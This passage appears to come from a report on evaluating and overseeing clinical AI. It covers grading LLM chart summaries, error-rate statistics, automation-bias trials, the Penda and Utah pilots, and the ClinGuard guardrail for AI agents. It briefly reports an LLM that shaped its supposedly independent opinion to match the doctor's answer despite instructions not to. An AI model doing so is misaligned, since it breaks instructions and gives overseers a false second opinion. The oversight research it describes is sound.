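Many silent trials also measure too little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer compared the outputs with clinicians' findings about the patients. Even that check can be imperfect. In *The silent trial*, researchers tested software that reads kidney ultrasounds, and counted a blockage as real if the patient had surgery for it. They acknowledged that the decision to operate depended partly on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences.

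To test the chart-summary tool, someone has to read the full records. The hospital should also log how long each summary takes, which documents fail to load and how often the tool receives a record it can't handle. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends similar checks for software that helps choose heart drugs.

If the silent trial goes well, a limited launch could involve three surgeons in one clinic, with a second clinician reading each record before the operation. The launch would reveal practical problems, such as summaries arriving after the patient. But three surgeons will see too few patients to detect a rare harm, and a randomised trial would give much stronger evidence of benefit.

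### How clinicians grade generated text

Two good summaries of the same record can differ in almost every sentence, so graders can't simply mark a summary right or wrong. They compare it with the record and classify the errors. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, uses three categories:

- **Omission:** the record mentions a clot, but the summary doesn't.
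- **Unsupported assertion:** the summary mentions a clot, but the record doesn't.
- **Contradiction:** the record describes a clot in the leg, and the summary places it in the lung.

Graders also need to rate the severity of each error, because otherwise a misspelt street name would count as much as a missing allergy. A useful test is whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

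An LLM's inferences are the hardest part of its summaries to grade. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, clinicians graded 31 summaries of calls about heart attack patients. One summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The callers had mentioned the patient's cirrhosis and altered mental state but not that diagnosis, so the graders called it a hallucination, although it may have been true. Several times, the LLM also reported a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. That error seems more dangerous, since the next team might not give the drug. Graders need written instructions, with examples, on how to count each kind of statement.

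At least two clinicians should grade the same summaries independently, and the hospital should report how well they agree. Simple percentages can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose that two doctors each find a serious omission in 25 of 500 summaries, but only ten of these are the same summaries. They agree on 470 of the 500, or 94%. But if each had flagged 25 at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

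kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score here is about 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors should discuss the 30 summaries they disagreed on, improve the instructions and grade a new batch. There are probably also some omissions that neither doctor found. If each doctor found only 40% of the omissions, as the overlap suggests, there were about 62 in total, and the two doctors together found 40.

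### Measured rates of confabulation and omission

Asgari and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest manual evaluation of LLM-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that clinicians in that study checked 12,999 sentences from 18 combinations of models and instructions. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or care. The omission rate was 3.45%.

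These rates look low because they are per sentence. If a summary has 30 sentences and errors are independent, a rate of 1.47% means that about 36% of summaries contain a hallucination and 18% contain a serious one. For the chart-summary tool, that would be about 35 seriously wrong summaries a day. The real figure might be much lower, since the 18 combinations were experiments and a hospital would choose one of the best. A committee should ask a vendor whether an error rate is per sentence or per summary.

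Studies of whole summaries suggest that omissions are more common than fabrications. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch academic hospital, 6.8% of the AI's summaries got low scores for completeness because of omissions rather than fabrications. Graders judged the drafts before any doctor had edited them, which is the right way to measure the software but doesn't show what the next doctor would receive. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 100 visits. The summaries were generally accurate but sometimes left out relevant information or included hallucinations. The errors had little potential for harm on average, though an average can hide a single dangerous error.

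Some confabulations are hard to spot because the event is real and only the reason is false. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, one AI summary attributed an increase in the dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. The doctor had actually raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the blood test that measures control had not been done.

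### Using an LLM as the grader

Checking one record takes a clinician about 20 minutes, so hospitals will be tempted to have a second LLM do it. In the newborn study, clinicians helped design and validate the scoring rubric, and a second LLM then compared both the doctors' summaries and the AI's with the full records. This method saves clinicians' time and can cover every summary. But since the clinicians didn't score the summaries themselves, the comparison can't show whether the second LLM found the errors a doctor would have found.

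A hospital can test an LLM grader before relying on it. Staff could take 100 summaries that clinicians have judged complete, delete one serious risk from each, and count how many deletions the grader finds. Some of the deleted risks should be ones that appear only in scanned letters, because a grader that can't read those letters will miss the same risks as the summarizing tool. Even if the grader does well, clinicians should keep reading a random sample of the summaries it passes.

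### The rule of three

Suppose that clinicians check 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that n summaries are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

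If clinicians check 300 of the chart-summary tool's summaries and find no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, or two a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find none, which would take 1,000 hours. Even at 0.1%, the tool would make one serious error in a five-day week.

Small tests reveal very little about rare errors. *Trial Files* describes a tool for summarising clinical trials whose developers had one person check 30 summaries for hallucinations. Even if a check of 30 summaries finds no hallucinations, the true rate could still be about 10%.

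The limit rises if the clinicians find errors, to about 4.7 ÷ n after one and 6.3 ÷ n after two. The committee's condition for the chart-summary tool, no more than one serious omission in 500 summaries, therefore keeps the limit just below 1%.

That condition will also reject some acceptable tools. A tool with a true omission rate of 0.5%, half of what the committee would tolerate, has about a 71% chance of failing because the sample contains two or more omissions. One with a true rate of 0.1% has a 91% chance of passing. The committee could reduce wrong rejections by testing more summaries, but it shouldn't relax the condition after a failure.

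All of this assumes that the graders find every serious error. If they find only 80% of them, a sample of 300 in which they found none is compatible with a serious error rate of about 1.25%. It also assumes that the sample represents the patients the tool will serve, which 300 tidy records from one surgeon's clinic don't.

### Why each group of patients needs its own sample

A random sample contains few patients from small groups. If 5% of surgical patients receive letters in a language other than English, a sample of 500 will include about 25 of them, too few to rule out a serious omission in one of every ten such letters.

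For this reason, the committee required at least 150 such patients in its silent trial. If the tool omits nothing serious for any of them, the limit for this group is 2%. Reaching 1% would take 300 patients, and another 300 for every other group the hospital wants to check. Showing that the tool works equally well for two groups would take even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, the hospital would need about 2,300 patients in each group.

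Including extra patients from one group distorts the overall failure rate, so the hospital has to correct for this. Suppose the tool fails for 1% of patients with only English letters and 4% of the others. In a sample of 350 patients from the first group and 150 from the second, the combined failure rate would be 1.9%. In the clinic, where the second group makes up 5% of patients, it would be 1.15%.

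When a hospital tests a predictive model on a group of patients, the number who have the condition matters more than the size of the group. Dutta and colleagues had data on nearly 200,000 visits and stays, but only 36 sepsis cases among patients recorded as multiracial or of another race. If the model caught about 80% of those cases, the margin of error would be plus or minus 13 percentage points. A hospital that can't collect enough cases should report the result as uncertain, and could pool its results with those of other hospitals that use the same version of the model.

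### Setting the pass mark in advance

Choosing the pass mark in advance also matters because the same system can defensibly be measured in more than one way. Dutta and colleagues tested the Epic model under different definitions of sepsis, using the threshold they judged best balanced for each. Its PPV was 11.4% under the definition it was trained on, 6.8% under the one US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 5.9% under the one used for national surveillance. But its AUC was highest under the quality-reporting definition. Someone who wanted the model could wait for the results, then report the definition and measure that made it look best, and the numbers would still be accurate.

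The written plan should therefore specify the definition of the outcome, the alert threshold, the sample, the grading instructions and what happens if the system fails. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) argues that hospitals should choose alert thresholds according to the action that follows. In his example, software reads heart tracings and refers patients for a heart ultrasound. A threshold that works for patients already referred to a specialist could overwhelm the ultrasound service if family doctors used it.

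The same reasoning applies to the sepsis alert. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each alert, responding to the 212 alerts per 1,000 patients at Mass General Brigham would take about 35 hours and identify 24 patients with sepsis, some of whom doctors would have recognised anyway. The committee can then ask whether nurses would help more patients by spending those hours differently.

The hospital should compare the tool with present practice, because doctors' summaries contain errors too. In the study of simulated primary care records, the AI's summary got a higher average rating than the clinician's in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary had a significant omission. If the hospital demanded a tool that never omits anything, it might keep using a process that leaves out more information.

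Comparing a tool with present practice can also set a higher standard than its supporters expect. Suppose surgeons miss a serious risk in 4% of patients when they read only the record, but in 6% when they also have the tool's summary. The tool would be making care worse, even if its own omission rate were very low. The committee therefore also required a test in a simulated clinic.

That test also needs a planned sample size. If each group of surgeons reviews 100 cases and finds the serious risk in 80, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the tool lowers surgeons' detection rate by no more than about nine percentage points. To rule out a drop of five points, it would need about 800 cases in each group. A committee that can't run a test that large should state in advance how large a drop it is prepared to risk.

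## Designing the clinician's check on AI output

Once a hospital knows how often the chart-summary tool omits a serious risk, it has to decide how surgeons will catch the omissions. The number of errors that reach patients depends on the software's error rate and on the catch rate, the share of serious errors that surgeons detect and correct:

errors reaching patients = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

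Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 2% of its summaries, or 200 in every 10,000 (about ten weeks of clinics). If surgeons catch 60% of these errors, 80 reach patients. As NIST's warning about over-reliance suggests, surgeons may check a more accurate model less carefully. If that model's error rate is 1% but surgeons catch only 10% of its errors, 90 of the 100 reach patients. The more accurate model would reduce the number of errors reaching patients only if surgeons caught more than 20% of them.

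A hospital usually can't improve a vendor's model, but it can redesign how clinicians check the output. With the original tool, raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% would protect as many patients as halving the error rate. The formula leaves out correct outputs that reviewers change for the worse, so the hospital should count those too.

### Five ways to arrange the check

| Design | How it works | Where it fits | Main weakness |
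|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides first | The clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's | Diagnosis and image reading, where both can judge the same evidence | It saves little time |
| Sign-off on every output | Nothing takes effect until a clinician approves it | Draft notes, letters and reports whose errors are visible on the page | Approval becomes a habit |
| Review of flagged cases | The clinician sees only the outputs that software marks as doubtful or dangerous | Large volumes, if tests show that the flags find most serious errors | Nobody sees an error without a flag |
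| Sampled audit | A reviewer checks a random sample | Low-risk outputs, or as an addition to another check | It doesn't protect most patients |
| Autonomous action within limits | The system handles listed cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician | Routine, reversible decisions with clear rules | No person checks an error inside the limits |

The share of serious errors that a flagging system catches is the share it flags multiplied by the share of those that reviewers recognise. If it flags 70% and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the system catches 56%. An audit catches far fewer, since a reviewer who reads 5% of the summaries before clinic and finds 90% of the errors in them catches 4.5% of all errors. An audit is useful mainly for estimating how often the tool fails.

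None of these designs fits the chart-summary tool perfectly. A surgeon who had to decide first would need to read the whole record, so the tool would save no time. Sign-off has the same problem if surgeons do it properly, because checking 200 summaries a day at 20 minutes each would take about 67 hours of surgeons' time. If they do it quickly, they will miss omissions, because nothing in the summary shows what was left out.

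A quicker arrangement would combine the tool with the nurse's three standard questions, which the dissenting committee member preferred. The nurse would write a short list of the patient's answers before anyone opened the tool's summary. The software could then show which risks appear in only the list or only the summary. If the tool omitted a clot, the nurse's list might still include it. This would take a few minutes per patient, and the hospital could test it in the simulated clinic.

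### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
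- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

Human oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The maker builds some of them into the product and may leave others to the hospital. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2028.

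Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve every medical output, so any of the five designs could comply. It doesn't set a minimum catch rate either. A surgeon could understand automation bias and be able to override the system easily, but still miss most omissions because the clinic gives her eight minutes per patient. The "support" that Article 26 requires arguably includes enough time to check the output, but the Act doesn't say so.

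### How often clinicians catch wrong advice

Experienced clinicians often accept wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

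Explaining the AI's output may not be enough to help clinicians catch its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with an ordinary model and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in anyone over a certain age. When clinicians also saw heat maps of which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could be due to chance. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but this didn't alert enough clinicians to the problem.

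That study used image models, but LLMs can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

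That average includes three cases with sound advice. If those three cases didn't contribute to the difference, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

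Doctors do better in some settings. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure in six difficult cases. Five experts had rated all the possible treatments in advance. The AI's advice was often poor, and doctors who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who received AI advice chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided doctors, a difference that could be due to chance.

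When the recommendation was poor, many doctors chose a treatment close to it instead of accepting or ignoring it. Such a compromise is easier with a dose of fluid than with a mammogram, which has to be put in a single category. The doctors still chose the AI's exact plan more often than unaided doctors did, whether it was good or bad. Doctors who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time, although the researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to leave more room for independent judgement.

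*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some reassuring evidence from real care. In its trial, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. A statistical test did not distinguish their notes from those of specialists without the assessment, so they were probably not copying it. The test did not measure whether they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

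A hospital shouldn't assume that its own catch rate will match any of these figures. The advice was wrong in 30% of the later cases in the mammography experiment and in half the cases for one group in the Pakistani trial, while the chart-summary tool might be wrong in 1%. Surgeons who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, so the hospital has to measure the catch rate with its own surgeons.

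### Comparing answers, checking sources and finding time

Asking clinicians to decide before seeing the AI's opinion has not clearly improved their accuracy, although it seems a natural way to prevent automation bias. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see an LLM's opinion before or after giving their own. The LLM could then list where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, and criticise both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75%.

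Doctors did better with the LLM than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after making their own decision, but the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The LLM alone scored at least as well as doctors using it, so agreeing with it was usually a good strategy. Deciding first has the advantage of preserving a record of what the clinician thought, which the hospital can compare with the AI's answer.

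Everett and colleagues noticed that when the doctor gave an answer first, the LLM seemed to adapt its supposedly independent analysis to that answer, despite instructions not to. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the LLM produce its opinion before it receives the clinician's. Otherwise, the two opinions may agree because the LLM has copied the clinician's mistake.

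A warning about a particular answer may help more than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each answer, a numerical rating and traffic light based on the average of three other LLMs' ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial tested the features together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light could also turn green for a wrong answer if the other LLMs made the same mistake.

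Links to source text make checking quicker, but they can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones.

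The doctors were initially right and the LLM was wrong in 48 decisions. The doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no source seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign how convincing the sources were, so doctors who already doubted themselves may have been more inclined to see support. The result still suggests that a link to a source needs to open at the exact passage, with enough surrounding text to show "possible clot, awaiting scan" and not just "clot".

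Reviewers also need time. None of these trials compared shorter and longer reviews, but the Pakistani doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and still accepted wrong advice, so time alone isn't enough. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. A hospital can therefore help by making the output easier to check as well as by lengthening appointments. For example, the chart-summary tool could list the documents it failed to read, so the surgeon opens two scanned letters instead of the entire record.

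### AI that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a primary care company in Nairobi, clinicians make the decisions and an LLM called AI Consult checks them for errors, which reverses the usual arrangement. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that leaves the final decision to the clinician. Whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, an LLM reviews what they have written so far. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore, if it finds moderate concerns. If it finds a serious danger, it shows a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

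An earlier version of Penda's tool ran only when a clinician asked for help, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Missing vital signs triggered a red alert, but Penda had to be more lenient about gaps in the patient's history because the tool was producing too many alerts.

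Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. However, the authors came from Penda and from OpenAI, which made the model behind the tool. The reviewing doctors also judged care from the clinicians' notes, so a tool that prompted clinicians to write better notes could make their care look better than it was. The share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

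A later randomised trial measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and more often recorded a suitable diagnosis and treatment plan, but the trial didn't show that their patients recovered more often.

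Clinicians' authority to override the AI protects patients only if they can tell which alerts to override. In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6%. At Penda, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

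If an AI that checks a clinician's work misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than she would have been without the AI, unless the clinician has become careless because the AI is there. But when the chart-summary tool omits a clot, it deprives the surgeon of information that he or she might have found by reading the record. Hospitals should therefore prefer AI that checks a clinician's work when they can spare the clinician's time.

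### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can catch an AI's mistake only if she can still do the task herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

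A drop of six percentage points is large, and the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational and covered 1,443 colonoscopies over about six months. The mix of patients examined without AI may have changed, or the doctors may have been busier. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it.

Penda's results suggest that AI can also teach clinicians. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. They may have learned to avoid mistakes, but they may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert. AI Consult prompted clinicians to reconsider decisions they had already made, whereas the colonoscopy software marked growths while doctors were looking for them. This difference might explain the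 contrasting results, but neither study tested it.

Skill loss would also weaken the hospital's plan to switch off the chart-summary tool. If the tool failed after two years, the clinic would depend on surgeons who had rarely read a full record in that time. A sensible precaution is for each surgeon to read a few patients' full records each month without using the tool. No trial has established how many records would be enough.

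### When the doctor reviews the work later

Google's g-AMIE, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), separates the conversation with the patient from the doctor's decision. The AI interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. It writes a note and drafts a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A primary care doctor later reviews and edits these on a screen designed for the purpose, then decides what to tell the patient.

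In a test on 60 scenarios with actors playing the patients, g-AMIE's interviews and draft plans scored better than those of doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked under the same ban on giving advice. The comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, who don't normally interview patients without advising them.

Reviewing the AI's output later lets a doctor work at a convenient time, without having to answer the patient immediately. But the doctor sees only what the AI asked about. If it never asks about blood clots, the note may still look complete. The doctor also can't notice the patient hesitate, so for consent, a nurse or doctor should still speak to the patient before anyone approves the plan. Delayed review is unsuitable for emergencies because patients have to wait for it.

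### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing whether an AI system can eventually act without a doctor's approval. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company if it keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

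The AI checks the patient's prescription history, asks her clinical questions, and either renews the drug or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Human review decreases in stages. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. In the second stage, a doctor may discover a mistake only after the patient has taken the drug. Becker's, by contrast, describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test.

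TechTarget reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, and reviewers considered 69% of those referrals appropriate.

For every 100 requests, the AI recommended six or seven renewals that a doctor disagreed with and made about nine referrals that a doctor thought unnecessary. Some of the disagreements may have been harmless, but if the AI had acted alone, all six or seven renewals would have gone ahead. Before the pilot, Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Planning urgent care treatment is a different task, so that figure was poor evidence of how well the AI would handle renewals.

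Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage and that the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The state has begun an independent review. Utah's licensing board has objected to the pilot, according to TechTarget.

Even if the first stage produced no serious errors in 250 patients, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 patients. Before a hospital lets a similar system act alone, it should require a larger sample and limits that the LLM can't change. For example, ordinary software could block the renewal of any drug that depends on healthy kidneys if the patient has had no kidney test in the past year.

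### Systems that act in several steps

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. For example, an agent might arrange a patient's move to a nursing home by collecting documents, checking her insurance and sending referrals. A clinician who checks only the result may catch a mistake too late, because the agent could already have sent the wrong records to five nursing homes.

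Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose separate software that checks each action suggested by an AI agent's LLM against the patient's data and the hospital's written rules before the action is carried out. The software can approve the action, return it for correction, block it or send it to a named person. It also keeps a log in which later changes can be detected. Because the rules are fixed, nothing the LLM writes can create an exception.

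Under ClinGuard, the agent starts at level 0, where it drafts actions but can't carry them out. At level 1, a person must approve each action, and at level 2, the agent can perform certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. ClinGuard lowers the level automatically if problems such as near misses or delays increase. It also raises an alarm if the checker starts approving everything. Hospitals could use the same alarm for human reviewers, since a surgeon who accepts 500 summaries in a row may have stopped reading them.

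Wu and colleagues have tested ClinGuard only outside live care. They inserted faults into proposed actions, such as invented policy numbers and tasks marked complete when they weren't. The software caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in data on artificial patients and 87.4% of 500 faults in real hospital records. But the researchers based the faults on the rules the software was built to enforce, so it may do worse with faults nobody anticipated. No proposed action in the tests reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests don't show that ClinGuard lets sound actions through. The team plans a randomised trial at Duke.

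Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, take a broader approach. They propose:

- a software module that examines the agent's decisions from an ethical viewpoint and records the discussion;
- conditions under which a person must step in;
- profiles of patients' preferences that patients can update;
- special tools and training for ethics committees;
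- a public collection of ethical test cases;
- supervised, time-limited trials in real care, much like Utah's pilot.

They report no test of the proposals. The conditions for human intervention are the most useful proposal for now, because a hospital can write them without new technology. For example, an agent could stop before any irreversible action and wait for a named clinician to approve it. The ethics module is less convincing because, if it is another LLM, it may share the agent's mistakes, and its recorded discussions would give a busy committee much more to read.

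### Who is responsible for an error that a clinician approved

A clinician who signs a note or treatment plan takes professional responsibility for it, whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. This gives patients someone they can question and the clinician a reason to read carefully. In a malpractice case, a US court will generally ask whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful clinician would have.

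AI makes it harder to determine who is liable for a medical error. In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) points out that a doctor may be liable for following wrong advice from an AI, but also for failing to use an accurate AI that was available. The hospital may be liable for its staff's negligence, and the software's maker for a defective product. When a doctor and an AI reach a diagnosis together, it can be hard to establish which of them caused an error.

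Aiersilan proposes treating the doctor and the AI as a single responsible unit, with a structured review in which the doctor must challenge or endorse the AI's answer. He also wants hospital rules that protect clinicians who override faulty advice. This protection is a good idea because clinicians may otherwise follow the AI just to avoid blame. Treating the two as a single unit is less practical because nobody can discipline software or take away its licence, so the doctor would probably bear the consequences for both.

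Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs blame and protects the system much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In the chart-summary example, the surgeon didn't choose the model, set the length of the appointment or decide which letters the tool could read. If the summary omits a clot and she has eight minutes to check a record that takes 20 to read, the hospital has given her a task she can't perform, but her signature would still make the omission look like her mistake.

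This objection doesn't excuse every error. If the summary links to a letter about a clot and the surgeon has time to open it but doesn't, she shares responsibility for what follows. She is also responsible for asking about the patient's history, with or without AI. A fair division of responsibility would follow what each party controls. The surgeon answers for the checks a careful surgeon could make in the time available, the hospital for the time, training and choice of tool, and the vendor for defects and problems it knew about but didn't disclose.

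Courts may divide liability differently, and the law is even less settled for systems that act alone. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's. The insurance could help an injured patient get compensation, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible for the mistake. Mello, the Stanford law professor, also thinks it is unclear who is accountable in the Utah pilot, TechTarget reports.

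A hospital can make responsibility clearer by stating what a signature means. For the chart-summary tool, the surgeon could sign to confirm that she asked the patient about earlier clots, bleeding and anaesthetic reactions, and that she opened the source of every serious risk on the list. She should not have to confirm that the summary is complete unless the hospital gives her time to read the record.

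## Monitoring, incidents, updates and withdrawal

The pre-launch tests covered one version of the chart-summary tool, one set of records and one group of surgeons, and all three will change. The governance committee therefore needs a monitoring plan before the tool goes live.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems. Staff check each system's integrity (whether it runs without errors, and whether changes to other hospital software have affected it), performance (whether its output stays accurate as care changes) and impact (whether it still benefits clinicians and patients). Each monitoring plan lists the measures, when someone reviews them, who must act on a change and what that person will do. Without a named person and a planned response, several people may watch a figure get worse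 for months, each expecting another to act.

A plan for the chart-summary tool could look like this. The trigger values are suggestions.

| What to track | Measure | Who looks, and when | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Records with a document that failed to load | Clinical IT, daily | More than 2% in a day | Warn surgeons, who open the missing documents |
| Outputs | Serious errors in 100 audited summaries | Clinical informatics lead, weekly | Four or more | Look for a common cause within two days |
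| Use | Outputs that go beyond the intended use | Clinical owner, monthly | Any advice on a drug or operation | Send the tool back through intake |
| Overrides | Risks that surgeons add or delete | Patient safety lead, monthly | The number halves or doubles | Interview surgeons and watch a clinic |
| Outcomes | Complications linked to a risk the summary left out | Quality lead, after each case | One | Open an incident review |
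| Subgroups | Serious errors in 150 extra summaries for patients with letters in other languages | Quality lead, quarterly | Four or more | Stop using the tool for this group until someone finds the cause |

Overrides are the hardest of these to interpret. If surgeons add fewer missing risks to the list, the tool may have improved, or the surgeons may have stopped checking. The audit helps show which, because a fall in overrides is worrying if the error rate hasn't fallen too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also suggests tracking how long staff spend on the output, IT complaints and near misses. It recommends regular reviews, such as weekly or monthly, and an extra one after any incident, sudden change in performance or software update.

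According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. Ngwu wants one named clinical owner. A hospital can combine these approaches by having all three people read the figures and giving one of them authority to switch the tool off.

### Drift

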